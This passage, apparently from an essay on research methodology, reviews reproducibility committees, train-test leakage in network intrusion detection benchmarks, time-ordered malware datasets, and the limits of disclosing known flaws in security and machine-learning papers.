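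Some conferences now have committees that check whether the code behind an accepted paper works. USENIX Security, one of the leading four, introduced one in 2020. The 2023 study found no statistically significant change in how many papers published code after that year (p = 0.068), but this doesn't rule out an effect. The test was also weak because it covered all four conferences, and only USENIX Security had a committee during the period.

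The 2025 study compared two conferences that have had committees since 2017. At ACSAC, code that had gone through the committee was more likely to run than code that hadn't, by somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec there was no clear difference. This may be because ACSAC's reviewers spend a month exchanging corrections with the authors, while WiSec's try the code and report a verdict. But submission is voluntary, and researchers with working code are presumably more willing to submit it, so the committee's work may explain only part of the difference at ACSAC.

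### Reproducing a mistake

An experiment can be flawed even when its code works. If a researcher leaks test data into the training data, for example, anyone who reruns the code will get the same inflated score. Heye and colleagues point out that committees concentrate on rerunning code and often miss such errors.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) illustrates this with the CICIDS2017 dataset. Elmrabit and colleagues had reported an F1 score of 0.997 for a random forest that separates attacks from harmless traffic. Campos repeated the experiment with a random split and got the same score. But a random split puts similar flows from the same attack in both the training and test data, so Campos also tested models on attacks left entirely out of their training data.

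| Data | Test | Best F1 for a random forest |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | Random split | 0.997 |
| Original | Whole attacks held out | 0.519 |
| Corrected | Whole attacks held out | 0.905 |

The first result was reproducible but almost useless as an estimate of how well the model would detect a new attack. The fall to 0.519 may overstate the effect of the split, because Campos also changed the features and the balance of the training data. Some held-out attacks also used tools absent from the training data, which made the test harder.

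Using Liu and colleagues' corrected data recovered most of the lost performance. Errors in the original dataset had apparently made it harder to learn anything that applied to new attacks. But part of the gain may have come from Campos keeping only the successful attacks in the corrected version.

### Time order and corrected data

Campos describes random splits as common in intrusion detection, but supports this with examples rather than a count. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a survey of 91 studies on internet-connected devices. The survey attributed near-perfect scores to class imbalance and biased evaluation, but this was also a qualitative judgement. Some researchers use corrected datasets, while others still publish results on the originals.

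Practice seems to have changed more in malware detection. *LAMDA*, *McNdroid*, *EMBER2024* and Hypercube, all released since 2025, include dates that make it possible to test in chronological order. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues write in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) that considering time has become essential to building realistic Android datasets since Pendlebury and colleagues argued for it.

They also surveyed 527 papers on Android malware, identified 42 datasets, and judged them by their own five recommendations, which cover the type of date used, repeated tests on different periods, the app markets, the labelling threshold and the number of apps. Forty datasets violated at least three of these. More than half mixed apps from different sources, and only seven had been tested on more than one split between earlier and later apps.

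This is poor evidence that researchers ignore known errors, because several of the recommendations were new in 2025 and many of the datasets, including DREBIN, were years older. A yearly count of papers that use time-ordered tests would be more useful.

Some researchers now plan their experiments around the published lists of errors. Alharbi and Syed's design for a Windows malware test refers to Arp and colleagues' errors by number and uses no data from the test weeks for tuning. Half the files in the test set are malicious, so they also plan to repeat the main measurements with more realistic proportions, including about one malicious file to 55 harmless ones. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, advises spending a week on Arp and colleagues' list before planning any experiment, and rates this above further tuning of the model.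 These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how common such planning is.

### Errors that researchers can only disclose

Some errors may be impossible to avoid. Arp and colleagues say that researchers can often reduce sampling bias but not remove it. Evertz and colleagues say much the same about leakage in LLMs whose developers keep the training data secret, and about wrong labels when checking them all would cost too much. Both teams ask researchers to discuss such problems openly.

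This is a reasonable standard. If reviewers rejected every paper with some sampling bias, they would have to reject nearly all research on malware. But it doesn't excuse most of the errors the audits found, because the papers didn't discuss 78% of them in one audit and 84% in the other.

Disclosing a flaw also helps less than it seems to. If a paper says only that related flows may appear in both the training and test data, readers can't tell that the score might fall from 0.997 to 0.519. A second measurement under stricter conditions would show the drop, and researchers can often make one even when they can't avoid the error itself. For example, researchers who can't find out what an LLM was trained on can still compare its results on test data from before and after its training ended.

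Researchers can avoid other errors by keeping a separate set of data for tuning, calculating precision at a realistic base rate, and recording which version of a model produced the results. Recording the version takes one line, but 62 of the 72 LLM papers didn't fully do it.
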